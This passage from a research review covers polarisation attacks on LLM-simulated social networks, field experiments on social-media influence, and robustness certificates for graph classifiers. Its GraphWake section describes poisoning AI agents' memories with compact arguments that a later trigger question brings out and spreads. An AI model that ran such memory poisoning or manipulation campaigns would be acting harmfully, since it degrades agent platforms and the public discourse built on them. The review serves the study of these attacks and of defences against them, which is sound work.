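Researchers can assign links and messages freely if the users are simulated. In *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks*, Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan (2026) had a language model play each user in two real networks, from Twitter and Reddit, and a synthetic one. The real networks are probably the two that Chen and Rácz attacked, which have about 550 users each.

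Every simulated user has an opinion between −1 and 1 and levels of stubbornness and activity. At each step, the simulation picks a user, with active users more likely to be picked. The language model writes a short post expressing this user's opinion, then generates an updated opinion for each user who receives the post.

The attacker controls two, four or six manipulators and wants to increase polarisation, measured as the variance of all opinions. Each manipulator moves to the extreme of the side it already leans towards and becomes more active and more stubborn. "Persistent" manipulators never change their opinions again, while "susceptible" ones still can.

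Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the manipulators: at random, by number of outgoing links, by betweenness (how often a user lies on the shortest path between two others), and by community. The community method ranks each community $C$ by

$$\left(1 - |\bar{o}_C|\right)\,|C|$$

where $\bar{o}_C$ is the community's average opinion and $|C|$ is its size. A community of 100 with an average of 0.2 scores 80, while a community of 150 with an average of 0.6 scores only 60, because its members have less room to become more extreme. The method alternates between communities that lean each way and picks well-connected members who share their community's leaning.

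Over ten runs of each setting, choosing manipulators by community raised polarisation the most. Persistent manipulators had much more effect than susceptible ones, whose influence often faded. Larger groups raised polarisation faster and further. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues show the sizes of these effects only as curves. The variance also includes the manipulators' own extreme opinions, although six accounts in a network of 550 would add only about 0.01.

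The countermeasures reduced polarisation, but generally not to its level without manipulators. Some made chosen users moderators. Neutral moderators always posted balanced messages, and contrarian ones argued against whatever view prevailed around them. Contrarians tended to work better during an attack, but without one they could increase polarisation themselves. Other countermeasures applied to everyone, such as adding random new links for each user, showing users older posts from elsewhere in the network, or giving them a 50% chance of ignoring posts from users with strong opinions. Making all users more active had a notable effect, because the manipulators then wrote a smaller share of the posts.

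### Polarisation through agents' memory

In *GraphWake*, Bu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied an attack that works through simulated users' memories. They rebuilt communities of 30 to 50 agents from records of MoltBook, a Reddit-like platform for AI agents. The agents discussed eight questions about consciousness and emergence, such as what it means when an agent writes that it "wants" something.

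In each of five rounds, an agent sees about a dozen posts, split roughly equally among the positions. The attacker targets 10% of the agents (three to five). In the first round, it replaces one post that each target sees with a compact argument for the position the target already holds. In later rounds, it publishes a neutral question containing a phrase related to all the arguments. The phrase leads the targets to retrieve the arguments from memory and repeat them in public, where other agents read and store them and may repeat them too.

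The study used two measures of polarisation. One is the variance of opinions. The other, adapted from the economists Joan-María Esteban and Debraj Ray, measures how far apart two opposing camps are:

$$\text{ER} = \pi_+\,\pi_-\,(\pi_+ + \pi_-)\,|\mu_+ - \mu_-|$$

where $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ are the shares of agents for and against a position, and $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the camps' average opinions on a scale from −1 to 1. Two equal camps at the extremes score 0.5.

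The attack raised the average variance from 0.098 to 0.146 and the average ER from 0.130 to 0.213. Bu and colleagues repeated each condition 20 times, and both measures rose in 44 of 48 combinations of question, language model and memory system.

Most of the increase came from agents that the attacker hadn't targeted. To test this, the researchers kept the other agents from seeing anything the targets wrote. ER then barely changed on two questions, going from 0.024 to 0.028 and from 0.052 to 0.053. Variance also stayed close to normal on one question but still rose from 0.124 to 0.155 on the other, so blocking the spread may not remove the whole effect.

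Targeting more agents didn't reliably raise ER. In one comparison, ER rose from 0.059 to 0.081 and then fell to 0.056 as the targeted share grew from 5% to 20%, perhaps because pushing many agents the same way makes the community more one-sided. Letting each agent see more posts had a clearer effect. With 10% of agents targeted, going from one post to twelve increased the variance from 0.071 to 0.136.

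The neutral question was the most important part of the attack. Removing it lowered ER on one question from 0.155 to 0.063. The compact wording also mattered. The longest passage that survived unchanged in an agent's memory averaged 85% of a compact argument and 38% of an ordinary one.

### What simulated users can show about people

Both simulations are about influence, and only among language models. Neither changed a classifier's label, so they provide no evidence about mislabelling or different treatment.

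Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues build some of this influence into their simulation's instructions. After every post, they ask the model for a "new opinion" and tell it that higher stubbornness limits movement. A real person can scroll past a post, distrust its author or forget it. The simulation therefore can't show whether posts change people's minds, but it can show what might follow if they did, for example that spreading manipulators across communities works better than choosing the users with the most links. That makes it useful for deciding which attacks and defences to test on people.

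The sizes of the effects are even harder to apply to people. The general pattern was similar with three different language models, but the amount and speed of polarisation varied between them, so there's little reason to expect any of the models to match a human population on either measure.

The objection that simulated agents are poor substitutes for people applies less to *GraphWake*, because its agents represent AI agents. Its results could apply fairly directly to platforms like MoltBook, although a real platform would have many language models and memory systems, and each simulated community used only one of each. They are much weaker evidence about people, who seldom store an argument almost word for word and repeat it when a key phrase comes up.

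### Paying people to follow or unfollow accounts

Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of adding links to real people, a field experiment reported in *How social media creators shape mass politics*. They recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some to follow five progressive-minded creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube from August to December 2024. Some of these creators posted mostly about politics, and others did so only occasionally. A placebo group got recommendations for creators who almost never mentioned politics.

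Recommendations alone increased viewing only modestly. The main results come from participants who could also earn $20 for each of nine quizzes about the creators' posts. They watched an average of 11 to 15 videos per creator. Around the election, their policy attitudes were about 0.1 standard deviations more liberal than the placebo group's. In January, they gave about 10 percentage points more to liberal causes relative to conservative ones. Those who followed the mostly political creators were also several percentage points more likely to report voting for Kamala Harris. The researchers found no effect on turnout, protest or other kinds of participation.

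This is good evidence that new links can influence people, but part of the 0.1 comes from the placebo group, which became more conservative. Chmel and colleagues think these left-leaning participants did so because they spent more time on social media when right-leaning content was prominent. An attacker who adds a link can therefore move someone in the wrong direction by keeping them online longer.

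A shift of 0.1 standard deviations is also far smaller than the shifts in a canvassing attack. If political attitudes follow a bell curve and each camp has half the population, moving everyone in the rival camp by 0.1 standard deviations would take about 8% of them past the midpoint. If MAC's 150 converts were typical members of that camp, about 12 of them would really change sides. The attackers could convert more people by choosing those who are undecided, but a small margin in the classifier doesn't prove that a person is undecided. The person may just have friends in both camps.

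Each of these small shifts took five new links, months of videos and up to $180 in quiz payments, while MAC counts each link as one unit of its budget. Chmel and colleagues suggest that their estimates may be too low for ordinary followers, who choose the creators they like and probably trust them more. That possible underestimate matters less for an attack, because its targets, like the study's participants, don't choose their new links.

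Persuasion was strongest among participants who felt connected to the creators and trusted them. Creators who rarely discussed politics probably had more effect per political video for this reason. A GCN's weights don't account for trust, so an attacker who uses a GCN to plan may choose very unpersuasive messengers.

Removing links can affect people too. *Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity* reports two field experiments, with 494 and 1,133 participants, that tested paying Twitter/X users to unfollow such influencers. Feelings towards the other party improved by 23.5% compared with a control group, and the effects lasted at least six months. MAC doesn't let attackers remove a rival voter's links to other rivals, so it wouldn't cover this kind of influence. However, people who feel more warmly towards a party may still be far from voting for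 it.

### Changing the feed

For a new label to affect someone through their feed, the platform has to show them different posts because of the label, and those posts then have to influence them. Most field experiments test only the second step, by changing the feed directly.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among the 1,206 who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, it raised the share who considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable by 5.5 percentage points. Switching did not significantly change partisanship or affective polarisation, the gap between people's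 feelings towards their own party and the other one.

Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes, in a sample three times as large. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the accounts people follow. The algorithm led some users to follow conservative activists, and users who switched it off kept following the accounts they had found through it. But the two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment, so they may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

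This result shows why links and opinions are hard to separate. The posts probably changed people's opinions and also which accounts they chose to follow, and those accounts then supplied more posts of the same kind. A classifier could use the new links to predict the new opinions correctly, but an attacker who added the same links without people choosing them might change opinions much less.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the feeds of 1,256 X users for a week. Moving hostile political posts down made users feel 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and adding such posts made them feel 2.48 degrees colder. Users also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling in the first case and more in the second, but these effects had disappeared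 by the survey after the experiment.

The effect was similarly small over a longer period. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. Some rankings promoted posts that might appeal to both parties, and one added news from reliable sources. Together they lowered an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap in warmth between the parties by 1.5 degrees. They had no detectable effect on empathy for the other side, support for political violence, well-being or knowledge of the news.

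The result only just reaches the usual 5% threshold, which would be weak evidence alone because the experiment had ten main outcomes, but it agrees with Piccardi and colleagues' result. The experiment changed feeds only on desktop computers, so it may understate the effect a platform could have.

Stray and colleagues describe earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram that separately reduced reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, removed political advertisements and brought back chronological feeds. None found an effect on polarisation or other political attitudes. The result for like-minded sources casts particular doubt on the idea that relabelling someone would change their mind, because a platform that mislabelled a liberal as a conservative would probably show that person fewer liberal posts.

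People also see more from the other side than a map of their friendships might suggest. Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues measured the feeds of X users during the 2024 campaign (*Supplementary Materials for The Elite Effect*). About 64% of the political content that Democrats in the control group saw came from the other side, counting only content whose leaning the researchers could score. Blocking political leaders' posts for 28 days made users less susceptible to misinformation and less likely to share unreliable content, but about half of the participants dropped out.

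Contact with opponents doesn't have a consistent effect on hostility. *Opinion Dynamics* reviews group experiments in which talking with like-minded people made opinions more extreme, while mixed groups became less hostile. But Piccardi and colleagues cite two field experiments on social media in which more exposure to the other party had opposite effects, reducing polarisation in one and increasing it in the other.

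There is less evidence that a changed label would lead a platform to alter someone's feed. Piccardi and colleagues describe a common theory in which users engage with posts they agree with, and the algorithm infers their preferences from this and shows them more. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) supports part of this theory with a controlled experiment, in which rankings that were personalised and rewarded engagement divided audiences more and led them to more extreme content. But in Chmel and colleagues' experiment, following five new creators didn't significantly change the political leaning of the other content that participants watched. Five links may have been too few to change how the platforms classified these users, or the platforms may have relied more on what users watched than on whom they followed.

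## What can be guaranteed for many nodes at once

The operator of a classifier wants to know the maximum number of labels an attacker could change. Testing known attacks can't establish this maximum, because someone may find a stronger attack later. A robustness certificate is a proof that a prediction stays the same under every perturbation within a budget, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

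### Certificates for one node

Most certificates for graph classifiers cover one node at a time, and many use randomised smoothing. The operator makes thousands of randomly altered copies of the graph, for example by deleting some of the links, and runs the classifier on each. The node gets the most common label. If the attacker has added a link, the random deletions remove it from many of the copies, and on those the classifier gives the same label as it would have without the attack. A few changes therefore can't overturn a label that has a large majority.

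The size of the majority determines $p_n$, the smallest budget at which the proof for node $n$ no longer holds. An attack with that budget may still fail, because certificates tend to underestimate robustness. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, which is often less accurate than the original.

To get a guarantee for a group, an operator could count the members whose $p_n$ is above the attacker's budget. This count is valid but often far too low, because it lets the attacker use a different altered graph for each target. In reality, one set of changes has to work against all of them. For a target set $T$,

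$$\min_{G'} \sum_{t \in T} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_t(G') = \hat{y}_t(G)\right] \;\geq\; \sum_{t \in T} \min_{G'} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_t(G') = \hat{y}_t(G)\right]$$

where $\hat{y}_t$ is the predicted label of target $t$. Both sides count the targets that keep their labels. On the left, the attacker chooses one altered graph $G'$ for the whole group. On the right, the attacker chooses a new one for each target. A collective certificate is a lower limit on the left-hand side.

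Suppose ten targets lie in separate neighbourhoods, so that no single change affects two of them, and one change is enough to flip any one target. An attacker with a budget of three changes can flip any given target, so the number of individually certified targets is zero. But three changes can affect at most three targets, so at least seven keep their labels.

### Bounding the worst attack

Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, which they first presented in 2021, turned this argument into a method for GNNs. In a two-layer GNN, a change to a node's attributes affects only predictions within two links. For attribute changes, the worst attack is at most as damaging as the solution to

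$$\max_{b,\,t} \sum_{n \in T} t_n \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{m \in R(n)} b_m \geq p_n t_n \text{ for every } n \in T, \quad \sum_m b_m \leq r$$

Here $b_m$ is the number of attributes the attacker changes at node $m$, $R(n)$ is the set of nodes whose attributes can affect the prediction for $n$, and $r$ is the total budget. The variable $t_n$ can be 1 only if the attacker makes at least $p_n$ changes at nodes in $R(n)$. If the maximum is $M$, at least $|T| - M$ targets keep their labels.

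Finding the best whole-number solution takes too long on large graphs. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore let the variables take fractional values, which turns the problem into a linear programme that standard software solves quickly. This lets the modelled attacker flip half a node, which a real attacker cannot do, so $M$ may be too high but never too low. For example, if each of the ten separate targets needs two changes and the budget is three, a real attacker flips one target and the fractional attacker flips 1.5. The programme then guarantees that at least 8.5 targets are not flipped, which rounds up to nine because the number of targets must be whole.

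The method can also limit the changes at each node or the number of nodes the attacker controls. The second limit suits a fraudster who owns a fixed set of accounts. In tests on Cora-ML, increasing the total budget beyond a certain point no longer helped such an attacker, because the controlled nodes could affect only a limited number of others.

On Citeseer, the average number of attribute deletions that the certificates covered rose from 7.18 with the simple count to 351.73 with the collective method. Each certificate took about 0.3 seconds. However, the average doesn't describe what a typical paper can withstand. It is

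$$\bar{r} = \frac{\sum_r r\,\omega(r)}{\sum_r \omega(r)}$$

where $\omega(r)$ is the share of nodes guaranteed to keep their labels under a budget of $r$. In the ten-node example, this average rises from 0 to 3, although a single change can still flip any of the ten. Most of the gain on Citeseer likewise comes from the attacker having to choose between targets.

Citeseer is also a favourable case, because its papers have only three or four links each. Political blogs have many more, so the blogs within two steps of any one blog probably make up a large part of the network. The attacker would then rarely have to choose which nodes to attack, and the collective method would gain little.

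The method doesn't cover added links, which is its main weakness for the attacks in the earlier sections. An attacker who can add links can bring any node within reach of any other, so $R(n)$ becomes the whole graph and the advantage over the simple count disappears. Schuchardt and colleagues excluded added links, citing earlier work that considers them less relevant in practice. That is hard to accept for attacks on groups, since most of those described earlier rely on adding links. *AuditVotes* (2025) does cover added links, but only for one node at a time.

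### Changes that reach the whole graph

Some GNNs use information from the entire graph even without added links. APPNP, for example, spreads its predictions along links for many steps, so any change could in principle affect every node. In *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022) dealt with such models by varying the random noise across the graph. They divided Citeseer into five clusters. When labelling a node, they randomly deleted few attributes in its own cluster and more in clusters with weaker connections to it.

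The prediction for node $n$ then holds as long as

$$\sum_d w^{(n)}_d\, |x'_d - x_d| < \eta^{(n)}$$

where $x_d$ and $x'_d$ are the values of attribute entry $d$ before and after the attack, and $\eta^{(n)}$ is the total that the prediction can withstand. The weight $w^{(n)}_d$ is small where the noise is strong, so distant changes count for little. Targets in different clusters have different weights, and the attacker again has to divide the budget between them. On Citeseer, this gave a better combination of accuracy and guarantees than equal noise everywhere, and in some cases accuracy was more than 7 percentage points higher.

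This gain disappears if all the targets are in one cluster, as the members of a community are likely to be. The targets then share the same weights, so a change that counts against one counts equally against all of them, and the collective certificate is no better than the simple count.

### A certificate against injected nodes

*Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (Lai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents the first collective certificate against attacks that add nodes. After the operator has trained the classifier, the attacker may add $\rho$ nodes with any attributes and up to $\tau$ links each. Because these nodes bring new links, the certificate can't assume that a node's neighbourhood is fixed.

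The operator randomly deletes each link with probability $p_e$ and each node with probability $p_n$ (not the budget $p_n$ above). Lai and colleagues then make a very cautious assumption, that a target's label changes in any random copy in which information from a new node reaches it. Information travels along a route of $i$ links with probability

$$s_i = \left[(1-p_e)(1-p_n)\right]^i$$

If a target has $a_1$ routes of one link and $a_2$ routes of two links from the new nodes, the probability that at least one of them works is at most

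$$1 - (1-s_1)^{a_1}(1-s_2)^{a_2}$$

The target keeps its label if this is less than half the gap between the frequencies of its two most common labels. Suppose the random copies give a target the label "fraud" 70% of the time and "benign" 20% of the time, with $p_e = 0.9$ and $p_n = 0.8$. Half the gap is 0.25, and a direct link works with probability 0.02. Ignoring the much weaker two-link routes, the attacker needs 15 direct links to a target to break its guarantee. With 140 new nodes and four links each, the attacker has 560 links, enough for 37 such targets, so at least 63 out of 100 would keep their labels.

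The full calculation requires finding the attacker's best allocation, which is NP-hard. Because a new node can influence a target through another new node, the calculation multiplies two unknowns, whether the two new nodes are linked and whether the second is linked to the target. One standard solution replaces each product with an extra variable and allows fractional values. With 140 new nodes and 100 targets, this adds about two million variables. Lai and colleagues noticed that they only needed to know how many other new nodes each new node is linked to, not which ones. This reduces the extra variables to about 14,000, and the programme takes around a minute to solve.

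The table shows the percentage of 100 randomly chosen, correctly labelled Citeseer papers that each method guaranteed, with $p_e = 0.9$, $p_n = 0.8$ and four links per new node.

| New nodes | Simple count | Standard relaxation | Smaller relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| 50 | 0 | 92.0 | 93.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 82.0 | 86.2 |
| 120 | 0 | 77.5 | 84.0 |
| 140 | 0 | 73.0 | 81.2 |

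The simple count drops from 100% to 0% because it must assume, for each paper, that all the new nodes attack that paper. On Cora-ML, with six links per new node and the same noise, the smaller relaxation still guaranteed 72.6% of the targets against 140 new nodes.

With only 20 new nodes, the collective certificate does slightly worse than the simple count because of the fractional values. Suppose ten targets each need four changes to flip and share a hub where every change counts against all of them. With a budget of three, no real attacker can flip any target, but the fractional attacker flips three quarters of each. Lai and colleagues recommend computing both certificates and using the better one, which takes little extra work.

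The noise in these tests was so extreme that a direct neighbour's attributes reached a node in only 2% of the random copies, so the classifier relied mostly on the node's own attributes. Lai and colleagues excluded settings in which it was less accurate than a network that ignores links. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) emphasise the importance of this minimum in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, because a network that ignores links is immune to changes in them. In their tests on Cora-ML, such a network labelled 74.0% of papers correctly, compared with 78.8% for an ordinary GCN. A guarantee against altered links is therefore useful there only if more than 74% of papers are both correctly labelled and certified.

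MonTi's attacks were also much larger. Each new article it added to GossipCop-S could have about 45 links, while each new node in Lai and colleagues' tests had four or six.

### Altered training labels

An attacker can also change the labels a classifier predicts for nodes by corrupting its training labels. The operator normally trains the classifier once, so the attacker has to choose one set of false labels for all the targets. In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) calculated the most damaging choice exactly for networks with infinitely wide layers.

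Guarantees against false labels are normally hard to compute because each set of false labels produces a different classifier when it is used for training. But an infinitely wide network with a suitable loss gives the same predictions as a support vector machine, an older type of classifier whose training has a known mathematical solution. Sabanayagam and colleagues added the conditions for that solution to the attacker's problem, so that a single optimisation covers both the choice of labels and the training. This optimisation has three yes-or-no variables for each labelled node and one for each target.

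The experiment used the two largest classes of Cora-ML, with ten labelled papers from each for training and 50 other papers for testing. For a GCN, the collective certificate guaranteed 86.4% of predictions against one false label, 55.6% against two and 46.8% against three. With four false labels out of 20, single-node certificates guaranteed no predictions, while the collective certificate guaranteed more than 40% for every GNN in the comparison.

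These percentages barely fell between about three and six false labels, and Sabanayagam and colleagues don't know why. For a GCN without the ReLU, a second false label lowered the percentage by 25.6 points, but a fifth lowered it by only 0.8. The curve for the political blogs was almost completely flat.

One possible reason is that there are only two classes. False labels that push every prediction towards one class leave the nodes already in that class unchanged. To do more damage, the attacker would have to push the two classes in opposite directions. If this is right, an attacker could change the predictions for every node in one class despite a guarantee of 45%, since the 45% could be the nodes in the other class.

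The exact method is slow, and Gosch and colleagues say it is limited to 100–200 training labels. Their own method divides the labels into $k$ parts, trains a GNN on each part and has the $k$ networks vote on each node. A false label affects only one part, so it can change only one vote. If a node's label wins by 60 votes to 20, it still leads by at least 41 to 39 after any 19 labels are falsified.

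Voting requires splitting the data into many parts, but graphs often have few labels. With 80 parts, each network for Cora-ML has about ten labels, and the accuracy of the vote drops to about 40%. Gosch and colleagues restored it to 70–80% by having each network first generate extra labels from its own part of the data. They used generated links in the same way to protect against altered links. Both steps depend on homophily, and the certificates were useful only when at least 60% of links joined nodes of the same class.

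Their certificates cover single nodes, but similar methods outside graphs have collective ones. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) applies a shared budget to corrupted examples, and *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) gives a collective certificate for votes among separately trained models. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) makes the exact calculation for infinitely wide networks fast enough for common image datasets.

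A shared budget might help less with votes on a graph than with separate neighbourhoods, because once an attacker corrupts one part of the labels, the network trained on that part can change its vote on every node at once. The attacker has to choose between targets only if different networks support them.

### Guarantees for a named community

A collective certificate limits how many labels change, not which ones. If at most $M$ labels in a graph can change, a community of $g$ members is guaranteed to keep only $g - M$ of its labels. Citeseer has 2,110 papers in these tests, so a guarantee for 90% of them still allows 211 to change, enough to relabel two communities of 100 papers completely. Bressan and colleagues' guarantee for finding fake accounts has the same weakness.

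The operator can do better by making the community itself the target set $T$. Schuchardt and colleagues' programme and Lai and colleagues' both allow this, but their published results are for random targets or all the test nodes. A community is probably harder to protect because its members share neighbours. If one change at a common hub could flip all ten targets, a budget of three would leave none of them guaranteed, instead of seven.

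Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Community Detection against Adversarial Structural Perturbation via Randomized Smoothing*, came closest to a certificate for a specified group of nodes. They tested whether a detection algorithm puts all the nodes in a chosen set in the same community. They ran the algorithm 10,000 times, randomly changing links before each run, and used the majority answer. The certificate gives a number of links that can be added or removed without changing this answer. Most of their tests used sets of only two nodes, and the guarantee became weaker for larger sets because the answer changes if even one node is placed in a different community.

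The same approach could work for predicted labels, for example to certify that at least 90 of 100 accounts keep the label "fraud". This should be easier than certifying that all 100 keep it. The right threshold depends on the use, since a campaign may be able to lose a few voters while a platform may care about every account in a ring.

A useful certificate for a named community would also have to cover added links and account for how strongly a change affects each member, not only whether it can reach them. It wouldn't need to predict the order of the changes. If it covers every graph within a total budget, it also covers an attack like MAC, which moves from one converted node to the next. But a certificate that assumes the attacker controls only certain nodes would have to include the converted nodes among them.

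Jia and colleagues add that a very large guaranteed budget isn't always desirable, because enough new links can change the real communities. If voters actually change sides, for example, a classifier guaranteed to keep their old labels will be wrong.

### Certificates and alarms

Operators could also use practical defences without guarantees, such as an alarm for dense new links between communities or for the signs of collusion that Choi and colleagues proposed. An alarm doesn't add noise that lowers the classifier's accuracy, and it is most likely to work against large attacks such as MonTi's, where certificates provide little or no protection.

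Smaller attacks would be harder to detect. The political blog network has roughly 1,500 links between the two camps. If all 311 of MAC's changes there had added links between camps, that number would have risen by about a fifth, and an election might cause the same rise without any attack. An alarm that identifies communities from their links could also miss the later stages of MAC, because a converted voter still has mostly rival friends, so a new link from that voter to another rival looks like an ordinary link within the community.

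None of the group attacks in the earlier sections had to get past such an alarm, so its value is unknown. Jia and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt to a defence without guarantees can often defeat it, and Gosch and colleagues make the same point about GNNs. Certificates, by contrast, hold even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

An operator could combine a certificate with an alarm. If the alarm reliably caught anyone who added more than 100 links to a community, the certificate would only need to cover smaller attacks. The guarantee would then depend on the alarm, which an attacker might avoid by adding the links over several months.
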